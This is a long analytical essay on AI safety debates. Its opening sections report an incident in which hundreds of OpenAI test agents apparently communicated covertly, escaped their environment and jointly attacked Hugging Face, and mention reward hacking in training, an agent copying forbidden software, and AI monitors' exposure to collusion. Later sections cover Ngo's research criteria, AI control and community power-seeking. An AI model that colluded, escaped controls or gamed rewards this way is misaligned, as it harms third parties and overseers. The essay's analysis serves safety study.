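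Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had also expected to find agents stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Others refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined, though METR says they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

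METR's figures for agents and messages are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. Because many of the records had gaps, they captured only a little over 90 percent of what those agents did there. There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though it and METR agreed on the questions together. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*,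 argued that nobody should call such an inquiry independent. METR says that, beyond what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of security mindset can point to how OpenAI handled the early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board. On June 27, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the software service crashed on July 4, OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to take control of it, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new way onto the internet.

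This is the weakness of ordinary paranoia. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about but still assumed that agents could use the service without escaping through it. After the attack, it removed the service from that research environment, so safety there no longer depended on that assumption. OpenAI's technical report advises organisations never to assume that any single control is fully robust.

Arbital also recommends treating strange but harmless failures as serious, just as the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, treat every crash as a possible security hole. An agent's note asking for a missing file is harmless by itself, but it shows that agents can communicate when they are supposed to be isolated. Investigating it in May might have prevented the attack in July.

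The number of agents also mattered. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 would succeed would be about 70 percent. The real agents shared what they found, so one success could help hundreds of others.

Pope's supporters can also cite much in their favor. Nobody has shown that the training process was working against OpenAI. The company's review of the research model's training found that it had rewarded the wrong things. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to get around restrictions became more common as training continued. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely, which is an ordinary fix to the training. And under Pope's own rule, OpenAI should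 have treated the agents as adversaries once they were attacking other computers.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Its usual safeguards might have prevented the incident. The company says its current monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. But by the earlier arithmetic, a company that ran 100 times as many agents would still have about as many incidents as before.

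Some people blame ExploitGym itself. One LessWrong commenter wants developers to stop using it, because it tells agents to hack and then gives many of them exercises they can't complete. The impossible exercises probably contributed, but the hacking instructions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI traced the behaviour back to ordinary tasks in May. One agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open, and tried to break into the software service to reach them. Another needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents for it.

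People also disagree about whether "adversary" is the right word. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. Both may be right, but neither point would have helped Hugging Face. A security engineer has to stop anything that searches for a way past the defences, even a system like AIXI that would seize its reward signal without malice.

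Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion. She thinks this incident was more than halfway from the cheating documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Within another six months, she thinks, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is her personal judgement, and it assumes the agents' ambitions and abilities will keep growing quickly. She acknowledges that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they easily could have if they had focused on human investigators.

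The incident doesn't show how often training will produce systems that behave this way, which is what Pope and his critics most disagree about. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Researchers could get better evidence by testing OpenAI's repairs. They could give thousands of retrained agents impossible tasks unlike any in training, and count how many looked for a way around the rules. If almost none did, Pope's confidence in ordinary training would look justified. If the agents behaved well only on the kinds of task that OpenAI had corrected, the company would have fixed only the failures it had already seen, like the client who kept filtering out last year's attack.

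## Worst-case focus and scientific understanding as replacement criteria

An attacker needs only one flaw, so security engineers worry about the worst thing a system can do. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo uses this worst-case focus as a criterion for choosing AI research. He thinks nobody can reliably sort projects into safety and capabilities by predicting their effects. He instead ranks them by whether they deal with a model's worst behaviour and whether their goal is to understand how the model thinks, because these traits are easier to see in the work itself.

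### Two traits instead of a forecast

Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance. Ngo accepts that very principled work of this kind might in theory also prevent rare disasters, but he says researchers face heavy pressure to sacrifice worst-case performance for average performance. The tools for studying the worst case are also weak. Red-teamers find only the failures they are skilled enough to provoke. A mathematical proof that a model will never do something would be better, but researchers would need major breakthroughs just to state most of the properties they would like to prove.

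Ngo's other criterion comes from the difference between engineering, which makes things work, and science, which explains how they work. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* criticizes the field because AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of cognition, but most now build enormous networks without trying to understand minds at all.

Ngo wants to promote only some kinds of science. He expects research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, to lead mostly to better optimisers. He prefers research on a model's cognition, meaning whatever goals, beliefs and reasoning it has, to research on its behaviour.

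Ngo takes this distinction from the history of psychology. In the mid-1900s, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists could study what people and animals do but not their mental states. Skinner's experiments with reward and punishment eventually led to reinforcement learning. Then Noam Chomsky argued that trained responses could not explain how people handle a huge range of new sentences, and Jane Goodall and Frans de Waal saw animals do things too sophisticated for simple reward-learners. Psychologists came to study both behaviour and cognition. Ngo thinks AI research is now about where psychology was in the 1950s.

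The distinction matters for safety because two models can behave alike for different reasons. One coding assistant may leave a failing test unaltered because it is trying to help the programmer, and another because it expects someone to check. Ngo sees the difficulty of inferring motives from behaviour as the core of the alignment problem.

### Nine kinds of research

Ngo combines the two criteria in a table, with a "pessimistic" column between the average case and the worst case.

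| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

He calls the placements subjective and explains only a few of them, but the likely reasons for the others are fairly clear.

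In the top row, scaling means training bigger models with more data and computing power, which improves general performance but adds no scientific understanding. RLHF adds little understanding either, but it focuses more on bad behaviour because it trains a model away from answers that people dislike. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs chosen to make a model fail. Ngo acknowledges that it has attracted plenty of rigorous science, but he classes it as engineering because the best defences are still fairly makeshift.

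In the middle row, optimisation science studies how training procedures affect results. Scalable oversight is further to the right because it deals with errors that people would otherwise miss. AI control aims to stop an AI system from doing serious damage even if that is its goal. Control researchers can assume the worst about the model's goals and focus on what it can do.

In the bottom row, concept-based interpretability looks for where a network represents a human idea, such as whether a sentence is true. Mechanistic interpretability traces the network's computation step by step, which might reveal a tendency that no test has triggered. Agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, is the mathematical study of what goals and agents are. Its conclusions are supposed to hold for any agent, however intelligent.

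Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner of the table and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum in between. If every step down or to the right counts equally, a simplification Ngo doesn't make, RLHF is only one step from scaling, although three companies presented it as alignment research. AI control and mechanistic interpretability are three steps away, and agent foundations is four. Debate and critic models, as forms of scalable oversight, fall exactly in the middle. The payroll project doesn't fit in the table because Ngo treats narrow product work as applications research.

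A commenter on *Defining alignment research* saw no great need for people to move from scalable oversight to agent foundations, and thought the move might even do harm. Ngo agreed, and said that a project's place on the spectrum should also depend on how feasible it is. This is sensible, but it requires some of the forecasting he wanted to avoid. Feasibility is at least easier to forecast, because a funder can judge whether a project is likely to succeed without predicting how others will use the results.

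### When rare failures matter most

An invented example shows when the worst case should come first. Suppose an AI system gets 5 percent of its tasks wrong, at a cost of 1 per error, and fails catastrophically on one task in 10,000. Its developer can afford one improvement. Method A cuts ordinary errors to 2 percent, while method B makes catastrophes ten times rarer. If a catastrophe costs C, the expected loss per task is

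(ordinary error rate × 1) + (catastrophe rate × C)

| Cost of a catastrophe | No improvement | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 10.05 | 10.02 | 1.05 |

Method A is better if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, method B is far better if the loss is 100,000, and they break even at about 333. The loss may well be below 333 for a payroll program whose worst failure means running the payroll again, but it is surely far above 333 for an agent that can wipe a hospital's records.

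Method B's benefit is harder to see in testing, however. In a test of 1,000 tasks, method A reduces the number of errors from about 50 to about 20, which is an obvious improvement. Method B only raises the chance of seeing no catastrophes in the test from 90 percent to 99 percent. To be 95 percent confident that catastrophes are no more common than one in 100,000, the developer would have to run about 300,000 tasks without seeing one, and even that assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A company that chooses by test scores will therefore pick method A, even when method B is worth much more.

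Ngo's two criteria are worth combining because, when failures are too rare to count, people need some understanding of what causes them to judge whether a repair has worked. Researchers can also try to make the failures common in the laboratory. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes research on "model organisms", in which researchers try to produce misalignment in controlled settings and then measure how well different remedies work. However, a remedy that works on misalignment researchers created may fail on the kind that arises by itself.

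The case for worrying about rare disasters holds even for people who don't expect AI to cause human extinction. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* rejects the usual arguments about extinction, but agrees that societies spend far too little to prevent catastrophes. It reports that businesses have kept losses from everyday cyberattacks manageable, while markets price rare disasters badly. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks.

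### Whether the average and the worst case compete

People who work on capabilities sometimes say that a safe system is a special case of a capable one. The alignment researcher Leo Gao calls this *the special case fallacy*. Climbing a ladder and flying to the moon both take people away from the earth, but nobody should try to reach the moon by building ladders.

Gao also claims that the average case and the worst case compete for the same resources, so improving one generally harms the other. For example, making a neural network more robust to attack generally makes it less capable. He tentatively explains this by superposition, in which a network lets concepts overlap so that it can store more of them than it has room to keep separate. The overlap does little harm on most inputs, but an attacker can look for an input that makes the overlapping concepts interfere with one another.

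If Gao is right, method B probably has a drawback that the example left out. Suppose it raises ordinary errors from 5 to 8 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100,000, method B's expected loss is 1.08, still far below method A's 10.02. The catastrophe loss at which the two methods break even doubles to about 667. Method B is therefore still the right choice for a dangerous system, but it is much harder to sell, because customers will notice three more errors in every hundred tasks and not the catastrophes it prevented.

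The trade-off probably doesn't apply to every kind of safety work. When OpenAI removed the software service that its agents had used to escape, its models didn't become less capable. Measures outside the model take staff time and may make a product less convenient, but they don't use any of the network's capacity. Gao's argument is most persuasive for adversarial robustness and less so for AI control.

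One reader thought Gao's argument was needlessly complicated and preferred to appeal to orthogonality, the idea that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If that is true, making a model better at pursuing goals in general won't make it safe unless someone also steers it towards good ones. Another reader thought alignment research should look much more like capabilities research than it does now, but admitted that this view rested on a very unpopular perspective.

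The orthogonality thesis establishes less than the first reader suggests, because it only describes which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A developer needs to know which ones training will produce.

### Barak's assessment

The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) that training so far seems to have produced models that become better aligned as they become more capable. He says the improvement appears on several measures, including how well models follow their developers' written rules of conduct. (The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate his intuitions and don't plot data.) In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally written for readers inside Anthropic, evhub likewise finds most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

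Barak doesn't think the improvement is enough, because the stakes are rising faster. As models become more capable, people trust them with more important work, so each failure can do more damage. He lists adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the scorer wanted) as problems that nobody has fully solved. In the invented example, suppose catastrophes become ten times rarer but each one does a hundred times more damage. The model would look much better aligned, yet the expected loss from them would be ten times larger.

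Barak's assessment supports a focus on the worst case but gives less support to Ngo's preference for fundamental science. Barak doubts that solving alignment depends on one clever idea. He wants methods that use more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience to users' intentions, and he expects developers to find them through repeated experiments. Much of that work would fall in the engineering row of Ngo's table.

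Barak's best news was that AI models could monitor other models, because researchers had not seen very significant scheming or collusion. Without this, he thought, progress on alignment might have stalled once people could no longer supervise the models reliably. Four months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. The incident makes the absence of collusion a much weaker reason to trust AI monitors, though it doesn't show that monitoring models have turned against their developers. Barak had warned that people needed to keep tracking collusion.

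### Proposed amendments

One long comment on Ngo's post endorses his general approach but proposes several changes. The commenter would replace "worst case" and "average case" with "robust" and "fragile". A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate failures, because they can amend the system after each one until they are satisfied. They need a robust method if they can't tolerate even one failure. The commenter prefers these terms because the situations an "average" covers are often unclear, and because rare failures can have systematic causes rather than being bad luck.

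By this standard, method B is still fragile. It causes an average of one catastrophe per 100,000 tasks, so a system that performs 100,000 tasks has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. That may be tolerable if the catastrophe is a deleted database and the company has a backup, but after a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could correct the system.

Whether people need robust methods therefore depends on whether they will get second chances. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He finds alignment easier than expected "because we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, much ordinary engineering will be good enough. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be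 enough time to learn from mistakes. The robust–fragile distinction is better than Ngo's original axis because it makes this disagreement explicit.

The commenter would also replace the contrast between cognition and behaviour with one between mechanisms and surface patterns. A researcher can study a model's internals and find only that changing one setting improves its score, which explains very little. Precise results don't guarantee understanding either, since scaling laws predict performance quite exactly without explaining how a model works.

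Finally, the commenter points out that alignment involves people as well as machines, and that people are confused about their own preferences and about what it would mean to solve a problem without undesirable side effects. The commenter hopes for a theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. Ngo hopes his field will eventually grow into a science of all minds, but his table has no obvious place for studying what people want. This gap matters because a researcher who could read every goal inside a model would still need to know which goals it should have.

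### Testing the science criterion

Understanding AI systems can also make them more capable. Two of Ngo's examples of this, interpretability and MIRI's theory of agents, are in the bottom row of his table. The table therefore does not solve the problem of capability spillover, and some of the worst cases of spillover may be in that row.

The commenter who proposed the amendments has a good reply, which is that deep understanding helps with both capabilities and alignment, while superficial methods are often enough for capabilities but probably not for alignment. Anyone choosing between research that aims for deep understanding and research on superficial methods should therefore choose the first.

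This shows that fundamental science is a better bet than tinkering, but not that it makes the world safer. A breakthrough that explained how neural networks learn might be worth ten years of safety progress and still do harm if it brought dangerous AI much closer. Companies have made huge advances with little theory, which may mean that they don't need any, or that the largest gains remain for whoever finds the theory first.

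Researchers could try to reduce the danger by beginning with the parts of a theory that don't let anyone build an agent. The same commenter compares this to assembling a dangerous machine, where it seems best to fit the dangerous parts last. But the commenter suspects that there may no longer be time for this, and that theories of alignment may have to become usable quite soon.

People also need to know when the science has succeeded. Ngo expects big breakthroughs to be relatively simple and easy to recognise, like physical theories that make precise and powerful predictions, so he is optimistic that AI systems could do much of the research and people could check it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* agrees that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, but warns that some kinds might be especially difficult to evaluate.

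*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes experiments, conceptual research (which relies on theory and judgement), and direct work on making particular AI systems more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for the AI systems now arriving. But designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of an experimental project, and he groups it with conceptual research. It is much easier for an AI agent to test which training method raises an honesty score than to decide what the score should measure.

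This complicates Ngo's view because agent foundations, the field closest to his ideal, is mostly conceptual. Researchers may be unable to refute a wrong theory of superhuman agents until such agents exist, whereas physicists can expect measurements to refute a wrong theory. Ngo's optimism seems better founded for mechanistic interpretability, where researchers can change a network and see whether it behaves as their explanation predicts.

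### The dispute over concepts

In February 2026, *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) went further and questioned the field's vocabulary. It argues that machine-learning researchers and alignment researchers have used different ontologies, meaning the basic concepts with which they describe AI. Machine-learning researchers used to think of a goal as a reward function that a programmer writes. They could barely make sense of telling an AI what to do in English, or of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Language models then made both ideas commonplace.

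Ngo concludes that alignment researchers should have paid less attention to mainstream machine learning. He thinks they wasted time translating their ideas and sometimes confused themselves. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralisation", the name for an AI learning the wrong goal from its training. The term implies that there is a correct way to generalise, which he thinks nobody has defined. He considers Open Philanthropy's push for engagement with the mainstream a significant mistake, and says he pushed for it too. He grants that mainstream researchers are good at making others more precise.

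Ngo then says that much of the alignment community is making the mistake machine-learning researchers made in the 2010s by relying on concepts too vague or confused for clear thinking. His examples are scheming, AGI timelines, the distinction between misuse and misalignment, and "alignment research", which he had tried to define less than two years earlier. He now finds the most promising new concepts among people at some distance from the groups with most of the money and jobs. These people include MIRI's former agent foundations team and several writers who think of a language model as a set of personas, or characters it can play.

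Gao disagrees about the personas. In a comment on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, he calls the persona work "unfalsifiable just so stories" and says he is not convinced it has produced anything of value. Though cynical about typical safety work at AI companies, he thinks it does more good than the persona work, because if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves, today's models will do the improving, so their alignment matters directly. Someone replied that the persona idea had probably helped guide experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. If so, the idea has passed at least one useful test by leading people to an experiment that could have failed.

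Bronson Schoen, another commenter, denies that researchers treat scheming as something a model either does or doesn't do. He also thinks it is unrealistic to halt experiments until everyone agrees on what honesty or alignment means. Continuing to experiment is the better method. Chemists measured temperature long before they knew what heat was, and their measurements helped them find out. But vague concepts cause trouble when people use them to decide what to fund, because two funders can both promise to support alignment research and mean different things.

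*PSA*, a post, claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its short list of those who do includes the Alignment Research Center, which is pursuing an idea of Christiano's, and parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations and debate. It classifies AI control as indirect work, along with policy and tests of capabilities, and says that research into understanding misalignment should perhaps count partly as direct work. Ngo's table nearly reverses the ranking of control and debate, placing control close to the alignment corner and debate in the middle.

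A reply to *PSA* calls the claim a significant overstatement. It questions counting the Alignment Research Center's speculative form of interpretability but not work that builds on current interpretability. It would also count the science of misalignment and efforts to make commercial models more honest, since people working on honesty learn a lot about scalable oversight even if they don't publish it.

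This argument about counting stems from a practical disagreement, which Halberstadt (2026) summarises in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*. Critics of work on present-day models say its techniques probably won't scale to superintelligence, so it helps companies release products without making the future safer. They add that it may prevent a visible accident that would have persuaded people to stop. Defenders say researchers are learning things that may still apply to superintelligence. At the least, defenders expect the techniques to make the next generation or two of AI safe enough to help with alignment research.

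A project can meet Ngo's criteria by studying the worst case and explaining it well in today's models, yet reveal nothing about later ones. A funder could ask applicants to name a result they expect to still hold in the next generation of models, then check it when those models arrive.

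## Suspicion and cooperation between safety advocates, companies and the public

A funder who checks applicants' predictions against later models is guarding against people who exaggerate. She can do this without disliking them or telling them what to study. Arguments about how adversarial safety advocates should be often mix up three attitudes:

- suspicion, which means expecting people to follow their incentives, including bad ones
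- hostility, which means treating people as enemies
- control, which means trying to decide what other people do

Suppose an outside group tests the coding assistant before its release. If the group is suspicious, it asks for the raw test records, because the company would rather have a good report than an accurate one. If it is hostile, it refuses to talk to the company's engineers and publishes whatever will embarrass them most. If it wants control, it lobbies for a law under which nobody can sell an assistant without its approval. Suspicion doesn't require hostility. Banks require two signatures on large payments, and the staff don't take this as an insult. Wanting control doesn't require hostility either, since people can be controlling toward relatives they love.

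### Ngo's case against seeking control

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) warns advocates against trying to control others. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. Its members raise large sums of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and recruit students. They prefer to hire and fund people who worry about AI risk, and they try to shape the values of AI systems and to keep some research and models from being released. Ngo says that nobody can achieve anything without some of this, and that it may be the right thing to do. But outsiders can't see motives, so they can't easily tell a group that gathers power to save the world from one that gathers it for itself.

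Ngo thinks the community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members judge actions by their consequences and power helps bring about almost any consequence. Many of them also believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and they focus on elites who share their concerns. One commenter asked whether the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, was really less power-seeking, and Ngo said he wasn't sure. But his argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because people can object to a group's power even if other groups seek just as much.

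His next claim is that the world defends itself against people who seek power. He gives five examples of backlash against AI safety:

- public criticism of decisions not to release models
- criticism of the field's dependence on a few very rich donors
- press coverage that treats AI safety as a conspiracy
- complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI systems will follow
- an "accelerationist" movement in favour of faster progress and open-source AI

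Good intentions do little to prevent suspicion, because people often judge a policy by how it would change the balance of power. Ngo thinks this is sensible, since people who want power can usually find a noble argument for having it.

Finally, he expects the struggle over AI to get harder. Safety advocates helped to found three leading AI companies when few other people thought control of AI was worth fighting over. As its importance becomes obvious, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in.

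Ngo therefore recommends that advocates seek legitimacy by informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He also wants them to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI, since they will worry more as the risks become clearer. In a later addition, he suggests that the most important practical lesson may be to stop thinking it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who thinks this way has to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and becomes more worried and seeks more control when those people resist. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) compares the AI safety community to first responders, who are very important but will make a mess if they try to do the whole job themselves.

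### Whether advocates caused the backlash

The five examples show that a backlash happened, but not that power-seeking caused it. Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible, so they would probably have clashed with anyone who wanted to slow it down. Ngo replied that attacks on open-source AI gave a scattered group of online enthusiasts an enemy, and that this played a significant part, perhaps the largest, in turning them into an organised political force. He mentioned accelerationists using flags to dare people to come and take their computer chips, and libertarians pushed towards the movement by a proposed California safety law. These anecdotes make his explanation plausible, but they can't show how large the movement would have become without those attacks.

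Another commenter joked that society also resists attempts to build legitimacy, since people who try to persuade the public attract public criticism, and powerful people reject plans to share power. Ngo's argument has a gap here, because if every strategy provokes a backlash, he has to show that seeking power provokes a worse one.

A reader who later gave *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* a score of zero accepted its facts but thought they hardly mattered. The reader argued that almost any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will divide people along party lines, because Americans' political and social identities now overlap so much. Only deep changes to the voting system, such as proportional representation, would prevent this, and the reader thought AI safety advocates could not bring them about. The reader concluded that advocates face a trade-off between getting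 attention and avoiding polarisation, however cooperative they are.

In a hypothetical legislature, two parties hold 50 seats each and a safety bill needs 60 votes. If few people have heard of AI risk, nobody will object to the bill, but it will probably never reach a vote. If one party adopts it as a cause and the other opposes it, the bill gets 50 votes and fails. Its supporters need enough attention to force a vote and at least ten votes from the other party.

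The objection makes cooperation look less effective without making control look better. Advocates who expect polarisation have more reason not to alienate the ten people they will need. Noosphere89, a commenter on Ngo's talk, thinks advocates caused some polarisation by campaigning before the public cared about AI. If that is right, polarisation depends at least partly on what advocates do.

Will Aldred, replying to Ngo on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that advocates should become at least somewhat more skilled at power struggles, even though this would be uncooperative. Noosphere89 went further and rejected the idea that advocates are on a team with the rest of humanity. In Noosphere89's view, human survival might require restricting open-source AI or centralising AI development, and advocates should be prepared to win the fight over those measures.

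I think this is the best objection to Ngo's advice, because a dangerous enough system might leave no time to persuade everyone. But it holds only if advocates would win against opponents with more money and experience. Whoever ended up in charge would also have to deserve to be, and the community has a poor record of judging its own leaders.

### The complaint about charity

*What just happened?* is about that record. In it, Ngo makes what looks like the opposite complaint, that alignment researchers were far too trusting of powerful people at AI companies. He blames this partly on "mistake theory", the habit of treating disagreements as honest errors when they may be conflicts of interest. He thinks people gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years after they should have stopped. He says Altman sounds and acts so sincere that people explain away discrepancies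 in his statements.

Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public discussion of what went wrong, and to use people's answers to decide whom to work for and whom to fund. He doesn't want a tribunal, because he thinks no institution is reliable enough to run one. He also wants people to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on. Ngo argues that if Amodei had said publicly that Anthropic intended not to advance capabilities, its employees and the alignment community could have responded more easily when it began advancing them.

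Ngo warns against using altruism as evidence of integrity. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's most generous donors, but his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud scandal. Ngo thinks a better sign of integrity is a willingness to criticise powerful people when few others will. One of his examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about the risks.

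Kulveit, whose group got little credit for withholding its ideas, objected that people listened to Kokotajlo because he had worked at OpenAI. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and nobody would have heard of him. A community that admires dramatic resignations therefore gives people a reason to take the job first. Ngo replied that groups which give credit for refusing such jobs will achieve more in the long run. That may be true of a small group whose members know one another well, but a large community would struggle to give such credit reliably, because anyone can claim to have turned down a job or kept a dangerous idea secret.

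### Whether the two arguments fit together

Ngo's two arguments are consistent, because people can distrust a company without trying to run it. The two problems he describes may both come from the habit of feeling responsible for ensuring a good outcome. Someone with this habit needs influence over powerful people, and so has a strong reason not to offend them. In 2018, an advocate who wanted a say in OpenAI's decisions had a reason both to work there and to overlook evidence against its leaders. Ngo's old downvote, which he thinks he cast for fear of alienating OpenAI, fits this pattern.

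However, his views have changed in some ways. In 2024 he wanted advocates to look for competence in decision-makers, while his later argument also requires integrity. This is an improvement, because Altman was already competent. By his own account, Altman is an exceptionally persuasive man who raised huge sums and built the company that started the AI boom.

In 2024 Ngo also said little about AI companies. His reason was that everyone already knew they sought power. If *What just happened?* is right, the public knew this but many alignment researchers behaved as though they didn't. Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the earlier post, and commenters complained that he hadn't mentioned this at first. They also thought it odd that he criticised safety advocates for seeking power when his own employer was seeking far more. He then added a disclaimer and a note about companies. The second complaint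 suggests that his argument applies even more strongly to the companies, but doesn't refute it.

Ngo has since faced the same criticism he makes of others. In a 2024 talk on third-wave AI safety, published in 2025, he described Musk as wanting decentralised, truth-seeking AI. A commenter accused him of believing propaganda, citing reports that Musk's chatbot Grok had been told to ignore sources accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. Ngo thought this example was weak but conceded that he should have distinguished what people promise from what they want. He guessed that Musk would favour decentralisation until he could centralise power himself.

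Someone who accepts both of Ngo's arguments would be suspicious of everyone with power over AI, including safety advocates. She would publish evidence when people broke their promises, and support checks that applied equally to her friends and her opponents. But she wouldn't treat every opponent as an enemy or try to put her own friends in charge. Hostility toward a company has drawbacks even when the company deserves it. For example, a person who joins a company to sabotage it gives every other employer a reason to distrust safety researchers.

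Regulation is the hardest case for this position. In reply to a critic, Ngo said that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking because they would make safety people the judges of which models to allow. Another commenter answered that asking the American government to restrict AI gives a person almost no power. How much power advocates gain depends on the law, since a licensing board staffed by their colleagues would give them a great deal of say over companies' products, but a rule that makes every developer publish its safety tests would give them none. In the same talk, Ngo said that an agency with a veto over AI releases would not be enough, and that AI governance needs checks and balances more like those in a constitution.

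### AI ethics and AI safety

Suspicion easily turns into hostility, even between people who want many of the same laws, as the quarrel between advocates of AI ethics and AI safety shows. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers working to reduce AI's harms attacked the letter for emphasising speculative dangers over harms the industry was already causing.

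Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe and reject the stereotypes behind this quarrel. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do. The stereotypical alignment researcher cares about human extinction and sees it as a technical problem.

Ethics researchers say that a small group of mostly white, highly educated men claims to speak for humanity while diverting money and regulators' attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Alignment researchers say that their critics dismiss catastrophic risks with insults instead of arguments, and call language models "spicy autocorrect" without considering what they might become. The vocabulary can also cause offense, because using "safety" to mean only preventing extinction excludes harms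 such as biased policing software sending people to jail.

Some of the disagreement is real, and better manners won't settle it. According to Bristow and colleagues, alignment researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to have different values. Alignment research mostly reflects concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research mostly reflects concern for those who are worst off now.

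But both groups want strong regulation, think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously, and support many of the same policies. They could campaign for those policies together without agreeing about the risk of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would put most of this work in one field, but adopting it wouldn't make the researchers trust one another.

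Bristow and colleagues worry about "sorting", in which people's opinions fall into two opposed bundles. Sorting deprives each side of "surprising validators", people who can explain and defend an idea to a group that would otherwise reject it. For example, a researcher famous for exposing biased policing software could probably do more than anyone at MIRI to convince her colleagues that companies should test for dangerous capabilities. If the two groups stop talking, nobody will be able to do this.

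The danger is plausible, though the paper's main evidence comes from climate change and COVID-19, where it says political division weakened the public response. Those disputes involved whole populations, while the one over AI is mostly between researchers. The danger also isn't a reason to stop looking for conflicts of interest. Ethics researchers have accused some political advisers of having ties to AI safety donors and companies. A journalist can investigate those ties without concluding that everything the advisers say about AI is false.

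### A field that mostly talks to itself

The alignment community's small size may help to explain both its reputation for seeking power and its reluctance to criticise companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field with its own training programmes, donors and online forums, largely separate from universities. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. To outsiders, the field looks like one bloc with a great deal of money. Researchers at AI companies often have friends, former colleagues or partners at the organisations that test those companies' models, so an insider who wants to criticise a company may have to criticise a friend or partner.

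The arrangement has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do it. People who already know one another can also start work quickly.

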